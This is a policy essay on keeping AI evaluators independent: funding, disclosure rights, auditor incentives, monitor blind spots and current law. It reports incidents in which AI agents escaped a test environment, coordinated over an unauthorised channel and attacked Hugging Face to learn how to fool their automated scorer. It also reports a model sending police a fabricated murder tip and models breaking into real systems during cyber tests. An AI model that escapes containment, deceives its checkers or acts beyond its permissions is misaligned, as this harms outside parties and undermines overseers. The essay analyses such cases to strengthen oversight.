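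Disclosure also discourages labs from refusing unreasonably, because an evaluator can report a refusal. The strength of this effect depends on what readers infer from the refusal. Suppose the key evidence would damage the lab in 20 of 100 assessments and be harmless in the rest. The lab redacts the evidence in 16 of the damaging cases and in 48 of the harmless ones, where it contains trade secrets. A reader who learns only that the lab redacted the evidence should think there is a 25% chance that it was damaging (16 out of 64), only slightly higher than the 20% chance before. If the lab had redacted the evidence in only eight of the harmless cases, the chance would be two in three.

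Broad redaction rights therefore protect a lab both by letting it remove damaging evidence and by making the removal look innocent. When a lab can redact only narrow categories of information, each redaction is more revealing. For the same reason, Apollo's right to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something could be quite powerful. Confirming whether a monitor was running in a certain week would reveal little to competitors, so readers would reasonably be suspicious if OpenAI refused.

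METR's announced right to say whether it considers Anthropic's redactions justified is even more useful. METR knows what Anthropic removed, so it can judge better than readers whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. But objecting to a redaction would mean criticising its host in public, perhaps while METR staff are still working in Anthropic's offices.

Transluce can disclose every request that OpenAI declined, but it can't list evidence it never knew to ask for, such as something an engineer might have mentioned in an unplanned conversation. The limits on talking to employees and reading their messages are therefore more damaging than they may look, because they also make it harder for the evaluator to say what it missed.

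Disclosure also leaves the lab with power over the next assessment. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. OpenAI will probably have read Transluce's first report by the time it decides how much access to give Transluce for the second assessment. This may not change what Transluce writes, but Transluce would be under less pressure if the two had agreed on that access before the pilot began.

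## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

An evaluator that criticises a lab risks losing its access, and its income too if the lab pays it. Yet in most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. The best test of how this affects what auditors report comes from pollution audits in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered annual audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

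The factories, the auditors and the regulator all thought the results were unreliable. A report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, whereas a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system, while the others carried on as before. The new system had four features:

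1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

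Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the usual system, where auditors didn't expect it. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did in the repeat readings. The auditors mostly avoided reporting suspiciously clean air. They placed 73% of factories just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, whereas only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

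Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories they audited under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest ones had reduced their water pollution. A few extremely high readings account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per factory, against costs of $1,300.

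But the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because of how the regulator penalised factories. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time, but it did so in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. More accurate reports changed the behaviour of factories that risked penalties, so better evaluations of AI may achieve little if nobody acts on bad results.

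### Payment was only one of the changes

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new system as a package and had too few factories to test each part separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If a central fund had paid the auditors but factories had still chosen them, factories could have kept looking for lenient ones. If auditors had earned more but nobody had checked their work, they could have gone on inventing readings.

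The researchers have some evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at factories under that system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else that changed then might explain the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors at factories under the usual system became more accurate after someone had rechecked their work.

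The experiment is therefore strong evidence against letting a company choose, pay and replace an examiner whose work nobody checks, but much weaker evidence against payment by itself. No factory in the study paid a fixed fee to an auditor it could neither choose nor dismiss. Such an auditor would have had little financial reason to please the factory, apart from a bribe.

Rechecking an evaluation of an AI model is also harder than rechecking a pollution measurement. A second pollution inspector can sample the same pipe a few days later with the same equipment. Two good evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive, so a regulator couldn't treat every disagreement as a sign of bias. The regulator could still check more factual matters, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported and whether the transcripts support its scores.

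### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between these dates to examine whether ratings depend on who pays for them.

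When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did, on average. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer.

This comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment, because the comparison with Moody's accounts for changes in the bonds themselves. But it covers a single switch by one agency, and higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974.

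Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that point towards bias. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments backed by bundles of debt. They found that one agency's team for monitoring existing ratings judged these products more accurately than its team for new business.

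Covitz and Harrison (2003), two economists at the Federal Reserve, found no evidence that credit rating agencies delayed downgrading bonds to please important clients, and concluded that the agencies cared more about their reputations. Their study covers ordinary corporate bonds, which many investors follow closely, and predates the boom in complicated mortgage products that ended in the 2008 financial crisis.

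Competition from an agency with a different source of income may also help. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to rate the same company. A lab-funded evaluator might be more careful if it knew a philanthropically funded one would examine the same model.

### Auditors who also sold consulting

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. When Enron collapsed the following year, many people concluded that Andersen had been too eager to protect its consulting income. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audited.

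Researchers have struggled to show that consulting generally made audits worse. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that spent relatively more on their auditors' other services showed more signs of manipulating their profits. But Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) questioned how that study measured fees and profits, and found no convincing evidence of bias using other measures.

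DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less willing to warn that a company might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts and found fewer corrections among those that had bought tax services from their auditors. This may be because an auditor who also handles a company's taxes understands its books better.

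These results are reassuring about consulting fees, but they are weaker evidence about the practice of clients paying their auditors, because the company paid for its own audit in all these studies. If that made every auditor slightly too lenient, comparing auditors with high and low consulting fees wouldn't reveal it.

### What keeps a paid evaluator honest

Auditors of large companies also have more to lose from an inaccurate report than auditors in Gujarat did. Investors read company accounts and can sometimes sue an auditor whose carelessness cost them money. After Enron, many of Andersen's other clients left, and the firm stopped auditing public companies within a year.

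Having many clients strengthens this restraint. Suppose an evaluator earns the same profit from each client. An honest report will lose it one client, while a softened report will lose it every client if the truth comes out and none otherwise. With five clients, honesty is more profitable if the chance of exposure is above 20%. With 100 clients, that threshold falls to 1%.

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a specialist evaluator is likely to have closer to five clients than 100. Its bad evaluations may also be unlikely to be exposed. Bankruptcy can reveal that a company's accounts were misleading, but a model that an evaluator wrongly called safe might never cause a visible accident. If it did, only the lab might have the records needed to show what the evaluator had missed.

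Reputation encourages evaluators to be strict only if clients want strict evaluators. Auditors in Gujarat could serve many factories, but the factories wanted lenient reports, which the regulator hardly used, so a reputation for leniency could bring in work. AI evaluators should face more pressure to be strict if governments, insurers and large customers read their reports closely and ignore those from evaluators they don't trust.

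Liability could help too, but someone harmed by a model might struggle to hold its evaluator responsible, particularly if the evaluator tested only a few risks. Heavy liability could also make evaluators too cautious to reach any firm conclusion.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's contract with Accenture is the largest announced arrangement of this kind. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models are aligned. Accenture expects to invest as much as Anthropic does, so the billion dollars isn't simply a fee, but Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly.

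When Accenture announced plans to buy Faculty in January 2026, Faculty had more than 400 AI specialists and already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). It had also helped more than 250 customers in various industries. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it could lose the evaluation contract without serious harm, while a small evaluator might have to lay off staff.

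Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group to help Accenture's clients use Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. According to TechInformed, Accenture also planned to give Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to tens of thousands of its developers, which Stanciuc describes as the tool's largest deployment.

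Accenture earns money when its clients trust Claude enough to use it. It could lose consulting work over a report that Claude was dangerous, even if Anthropic never threatened to retaliate. Andersen's consulting income gave it a reason to keep Enron happy, but Andersen wasn't helping other companies adopt Enron's products.

Accenture has some protection against this pressure because it announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). If its clients abandoned Claude, Accenture could help them move to GPT models, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic. But a rival of Anthropic's might suspect it of being too harsh on one lab and too soft on another.

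On the day Anthropic announced the contract, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders published an open letter on how labs should treat embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that these evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier labs. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition. The signatories also ask for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after unflattering findings, which would protect them more than an expectation of future investment.

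Anthropic has been open about the weakness of paying the evaluator directly, and argues that better forms of funding don't exist yet. This is a reasonable defence of starting with direct payment, but it will become less convincing if the contract runs for five years and Anthropic has done little to create an alternative.

### Evaluators that refuse lab money

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends taking payment from labs, at least until the field develops better sources of income. Apollo generally asks for a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result and accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a lab must stay out of Apollo's evaluations of it.

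The Gujarat experiment shows why a fair price helps, since a very cheap audit may mean that nobody did the work. A payment for a defined job is also easier to judge than a general grant, which an evaluator might come to rely on without anyone knowing what the lab expected in return. But Apollo's rules don't stop a lab from hiring another evaluator next time.

METR and AVERI, a nonprofit institute led by Miles Brundage, avoid this problem by refusing cash from labs. AVERI also refuses cash from the labs' executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI does accept free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Relying on labs for free model use is less dangerous than relying on them for salaries, particularly when several labs provide it, but an evaluator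 that lost this access would have to buy model time or run fewer tests.

METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months of 2026, so it could probably afford what it needs from public services, but it can't buy access to a model that a lab hasn't released. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the Frontier Risk Report relied on four labs' internal models and non-public information. Any of those labs could refuse to take part next time.

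So far this dependence hasn't prevented METR from finding faults. In October 2026, it reported "a number of novel vulnerabilities" in OpenAI's internal monitoring system after one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking it. However, OpenAI had its own reasons to want those faults found, because it could then repair them.

Undisclosed payments are the easiest kind to avoid. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes a list of its clients, including xAI, which paid for model evaluations in 2025. Epoch learned the value of disclosure from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems it released in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the project and could see most of the problems, but its agreement with Epoch prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until OpenAI announced a strong score on the problems the following month.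 Epoch later admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's role.

Philanthropists may have ties to labs as well. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki. So was Dustin Moskovitz, who provides much of the money for Coefficient Giving, another large funder of the field. An evaluator that takes money from a donor with shares in a lab should disclose the connection, especially when it assesses that lab or its competitors. The donor could still want the lab evaluated strictly, and may have invested out of concern about safety. METR excludes one source of lab-linked money by refusing donations that lab employees make or direct.

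Government funding avoids private shareholdings but brings other interests. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the same department as Sovereign AI, a public fund that invests in British AI companies. James Wise, who chairs the fund, said in Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* that "we can literally go to AISI and ask them what they think" about companies. Those conversations could lead to better investments, but the relationship could become awkward if the institute had to publish criticism of a company its own department had invested public money in.

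### Who chooses, who pays and who can dismiss

The table compares the main ways to fund an evaluator. Real arrangements often mix them, so it shows each in its simplest form.

| Funding | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | The lab | The lab | The lab | Accenture at Anthropic |
| Pooled levy | A body that no single lab controls | All labs, under a fixed formula | That body | America's oversight board for company auditors |
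| Government grant | A ministry or agency | Taxpayers | The government | AI Security Institute |
| Insurer funding | Insurers or their shared institute | Insurers, from premiums | Insurers | Car crash tests in America |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator proposes its own work | Donors | Donors, by ending their grants | METR |

A pooled levy comes closest to the Gujarat reform because the labs still bear the cost but can't reward or punish an individual evaluator. The levy would have to be compulsory to remove their influence, because if five labs contributed equally to a voluntary fund, any one could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the fund's budget. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding for audits on a large scale, according to MINT Research.

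The body that runs the pool must also pay enough. In England, a central organisation appoints auditors for almost all local councils and sets the fees that councils pay. This stops councils from choosing a lenient auditor, but low fees and a shortage of auditors contributed to delays. By the September 2023 deadline, auditors had finished only 1% of that year's audits of councils and other local bodies.

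Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factories, since few organisations can assess a frontier model and they specialise in different risks. A lottery could assign a biology specialist to test for deception. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client takes long. A pool could likewise appoint a lab's evaluator for, say, three years and allow dismissal only for misconduct or poor work.

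Government grants can pay for work that has no commercial customer, and public evaluators may get access to classified information about weapons. But a new government can change their priorities or cut their budgets. A long-term budget and a director whom ministers can't easily remove would reduce that risk, as would a second evaluator with a different funder.

Insurers are attractive funders because they lose money when an evaluator misses a danger they cover. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models earned a good or acceptable rating, and manufacturers then strengthened many of their cars.

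But an evaluator can't buy a lab's unreleased model the way the institute can buy a car from a dealer. An insurer could demand access as a condition of covering the lab, but it would care most about harms that might lead to claims. It would have much less reason to pay for research into a catastrophe so large that the policy excluded it or the insurer couldn't survive it.

A lab can turn an evaluator away, no matter who pays, unless a law or contract requires the lab to cooperate. The Gujarat reform didn't have to solve this problem, because the regulator could already close a factory and disconnect its water and electricity if the factory failed to submit an audit.

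## What would oversight lose if outside tools and evaluators were absorbed?

An outside evaluator, whoever pays it, finds faults, checks a lab's claims, compares labs, gives them a reason to be careful, and informs the public and regulators. If a lab bought the evaluator or replaced it with employees, some of this work would continue almost unchanged, but some would become impossible.

In-house teams are often best at finding faults because they know the model and can examine it every day. But their findings go to managers who also have a launch date to meet and who decide what the team looks for. The AI Security Institute argues that third parties have more legitimacy partly because they have no conflict of interest in choosing which risks to evaluate.

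A good in-house team will also catch many mistakes in a lab's claims, but outsiders can't tell whether managers listened. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It broadly agreed with Anthropic but thought the alignment tests might be less sensitive than they seemed, because the model could have recognised them as tests. It also noted minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. An Anthropic employee could have made the same criticisms, but the public might never have seen them.

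Outside evaluators can test several labs' models in the same way. A lab that absorbed them could still test its rivals' released models, but rivals would be unlikely to let it test unreleased ones, and customers would doubt a ranking that put the lab first. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). These totals don't show which model is safer, because they also depend on how often each model ran and on which tasks. Comparisons also need every lab's cooperation, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic had withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute before release.

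In-house reviewers can discourage carelessness among engineers, but they have little power over the executives who employ them. Expecting outside review can make the whole company more careful. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth case, from January, in a batch that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Without METR's involvement, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the fourth case.

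Anthropic and OpenAI both published long accounts of their failures in 2026, but they chose when to publish and what to include. The law doesn't always require labs to report such failures to regulators. Europe's reporting rules, for example, may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

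### Two monitors with the same blind spot

Even an honest lab could have trouble checking itself if its tools all tend to miss the same things. In an invented example, a lab's agents carry out 1,000 harmful actions, and its first monitor misses 100 of them. The table shows how much three different second monitors would help.

| Second monitor | Actions it misses on its own | Actions both monitors miss |
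|---|---|---|
| Equally good, with independent misses | 100 | 10 |
| Equally good, but misses 60% of what the first one misses | 100 | 60 |
| Worse, but with independent misses | 300 | 30 |

The first two monitors would score the same if the lab tested them separately, yet one pair misses six times as many harmful actions as the other. The third is much worse on its own, but as a second check it is twice as good as the one that shares the first monitor's weaknesses. An outside tool can therefore be worth keeping even if the lab's own tool scores higher in every test.

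METR and its colleague from Redwood Research faced a similar problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had only a few days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. According to METR's report, it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second review, also by an AI agent, suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

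Here a second check made things worse, but the investigators didn't compare GPT-5.6 Sol with another developer's model. Claude or Gemini might have made the same mistake.

Broader studies suggest that models share weaknesses, though not only within one company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (The 60% in the illustration measures something different, the chance that the second monitor fails when the first one does.) Models from the same provider tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did large and accurate models from different providers.

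Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models could often recognise their own writing and scored it higher than human readers thought it deserved. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that models used as judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them.

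These studies support the idea behind the illustration but not its numbers. They mostly used exam questions and short pieces of writing, and the overlap may be different for monitors that look for dangerous behaviour. They also show that a tool's owner matters less here than how the tool works. An outside monitor that uses GPT to judge GPT may share GPT's blind spots, while OpenAI could reduce the overlap by using a rival's model. But a lab has commercial reasons not to send its most sensitive transcripts to a competitor, so its monitors will probably run on its own models.

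### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had got out of an OpenAI test environment. The table shows who noticed what, based on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders handling the July alert were unaware of the message board |
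| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring | Suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring | A problem that staff traced to agents taking over an internal service | OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| Around 13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder in its systems | It removed the intruder and told the public on 16 July |
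| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July |

OpenAI had three warnings before the attack, so its main failure was in responding to them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs. Hugging Face, which had no access to OpenAI's records, detected the attack about a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

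METR and Redwood helped explain the attack after it happened. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test. The investigators told Forlini (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

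OpenAI's own account also describes the agents' worries about the scorer, but it treats their search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack. The difference affects how a developer can prevent another one. Keeping answers out of reach can discourage agents from stealing them, but it won't help if the agents already have the answers and are trying to deceive whoever checks their work.

The investigators also improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and provided a much fuller, overlapping set of 1,196. An in-house team could have asked for the same records but would have faced less pressure to explain the gaps publicly.

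OpenAI had limited the investigators to seven questions about a period it chose, under an agreement that excluded its safeguards and its response. They therefore couldn't examine why the June alert hadn't stopped the test. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's explanation, although the company asked outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The subtitle of *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the new details "scary" and the investigation's limits "terrifying".

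METR had set out what a thorough inquiry would need, including the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI, its team spoke with nine researchers and read the agents' full reasoning, but couldn't run the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had cut off access to the model after the attack.

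METR also admitted that its team knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of the team's decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. The team stands by its conclusions, but the admission shows that a lab can influence an evaluator without owning it, paying it or asking it to change anything.

### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described several kinds of misbehaviour on real websites, including some belonging to federal, state or local government agencies in America. In the most widely reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

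The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

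This case supports in-house monitoring in one respect, because Anthropic alerted the police. An outsider testing the public version of Haiku probably would not have discovered it, since the tip came from one of Anthropic's internal tests.

But the delay must have included time before Anthropic noticed the tip, and may have included time before it decided to tell anyone. An assessor with access to Anthropic's records could have reported how long each part took. The assessor could also have set a deadline for notifying people in future, or at least said publicly that Anthropic lacked one.

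Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but readers can't check that judgement when they don't know who was affected. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved because they had asked it not to and because naming them might have exposed weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, and Anthropic did notify every government agency concerned and brief the White House. The Philadelphia police, who did speak publicly, stressed that such cases involve grieving families.

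### The case for in-house tools

The strongest argument for in-house tools is that they can run all the time. METR and Redwood visited OpenAI only after the attack. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic has built to detect when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human. An outside evaluator that visits a few times a year can't do this.

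OpenAI makes a similar argument about its own monitors, which read a model's reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the attack. But even a somewhat worse system might have given staff time to stop the test.

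The monitors didn't help in July because OpenAI wasn't running them on those tests. It has since required them for any training or test that gives its more capable models access to tools. Staff should now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes will probably prevent more harm than another outside report would. But outsiders can still help by asking which activities have no monitor, since in-house staff may take those gaps for granted.

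Labs also have far more money and computing power. In its wider search, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged, whereas METR and Redwood worked with about 1,300. That smaller inquiry used roughly $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided free. Few independent organisations could afford to repeat it at full price.

Outside evaluators also cause problems. All four break-ins that Anthropic found came from tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access. The AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests of Mythos 5, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute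 published a report on these failures and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

An outside test isn't necessarily safer or more careful than an in-house one. A lab's own excellent monitors might well prevent more accidents than a mediocre outside evaluator, but labs seldom have to choose between the two. Anthropic didn't have to exclude METR to build its classifier, and METR and the classifier would probably catch different problems.

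### Losing a vendor and losing an assessor

An insurance company whose guardrail vendor closes loses a useful tool but can usually recover. It might pay more, spend a few months moving its rules to a new product, or accept the lab's free filter. It can test the new tool on old claims to see whether it works.

The wider public can also suffer if too many companies use the same filter. When several hundred insurers and banks all rely on the lab's filter, an attacker who finds a way past it may be able to exploit all of them until the lab repairs it. Using separate vendors limits the damage to customers of the guardrail that failed, provided that the vendors' products don't all depend on the same model.

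Relying on a lab's filter can also hinder the response to an emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' guardrails blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and did in hours work that would usually take days. The guardrails had a legitimate purpose, but Hugging Face needed an alternative that no lab controlled.

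The loss of an assessor is harder to notice because customers would see no fault in the product. If the lab's own staff missed a problem, or a manager overruled them, the public might learn of it only after an accident. Some of the people at risk might never have dealt with the lab.

An assessor is also harder to replace than a vendor, because a new assessor needs a lab's permission to see what its predecessor saw, while a new guardrail company can start with public models and a few customers. Government evaluators could do some of the work if they had the staff and access. Otherwise, only the lab could judge whether it still needed an outside assessor.

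## Which rules and institutions could keep oversight independent?

A law could take away a lab's power to decide whether it still needs an outside assessor. But a rule that prevents one failure of oversight may not prevent another. For example, barring a lab from buying an evaluator doesn't require the lab to give that evaluator access.

| What goes wrong | Remedy | Main cost | How it could fail |
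|---|---|---|---|
| A lab buys a toolmaker or evaluator | Merger review, or a ban on using an evaluator the lab part-owns | Founders lose a possible buyer | The lab hires the staff instead |
| A lab gives its own tools better access than outside tools | A duty to share interfaces | More ways for secrets to leak | The lab has no comparable product, so it has nothing to share |
| A lab turns evaluators away | Compulsory audits with a right of access | Money, staff time and perhaps slower releases | The lab picks the most lenient auditor |
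| An evaluator depends on a lab's money | Pooled funding | A levy, and a body to run it | The labs gain control of that body |
| An evaluator or employee can't speak | Publication rights and legal protection | Some secrets get out | Exceptions for confidential material swallow the rule |

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally means models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but the Act lets them do all the testing themselves. They must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

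The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories must test their systemic-risk models themselves and also have qualified outsiders evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a call that offers a low fee and requires strict secrecy may attract nobody.

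Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can restrict or withdraw a model from the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR and Apollo have no comparable power. But the Commission can evaluate a model only to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer complies when documents haven't settled the question. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a model that a lab uses only internally may escape inspection.

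American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A lab could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. Developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

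New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The two laws and Illinois' SB 315 share a framework of published safety plans, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Neither California nor New York requires labs to give outside evaluators access.

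### Rules on ownership and interfaces

In America, companies generally have to notify competition authorities of a deal only if it is worth more than about $134 million, well above Promptfoo's reported value in 2025. The authorities can investigate smaller deals, but someone has to alert them.

Lawmakers could make labs report every purchase of a safety company. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Google and other designated gatekeepers to tell the Commission about any digital company they plan to buy. Deciding what to do about a deal is harder than reporting it. Regulators reviewing a merger mainly consider whether customers would still have alternatives, as the Commission did with Wiz, and customers of a small testing tool usually would. An authority could approve a deal on condition that the tool keeps supporting rival labs' models for, say, five years. Someone would then have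 to check that support for each new Claude or Gemini model arrived on time and worked properly.

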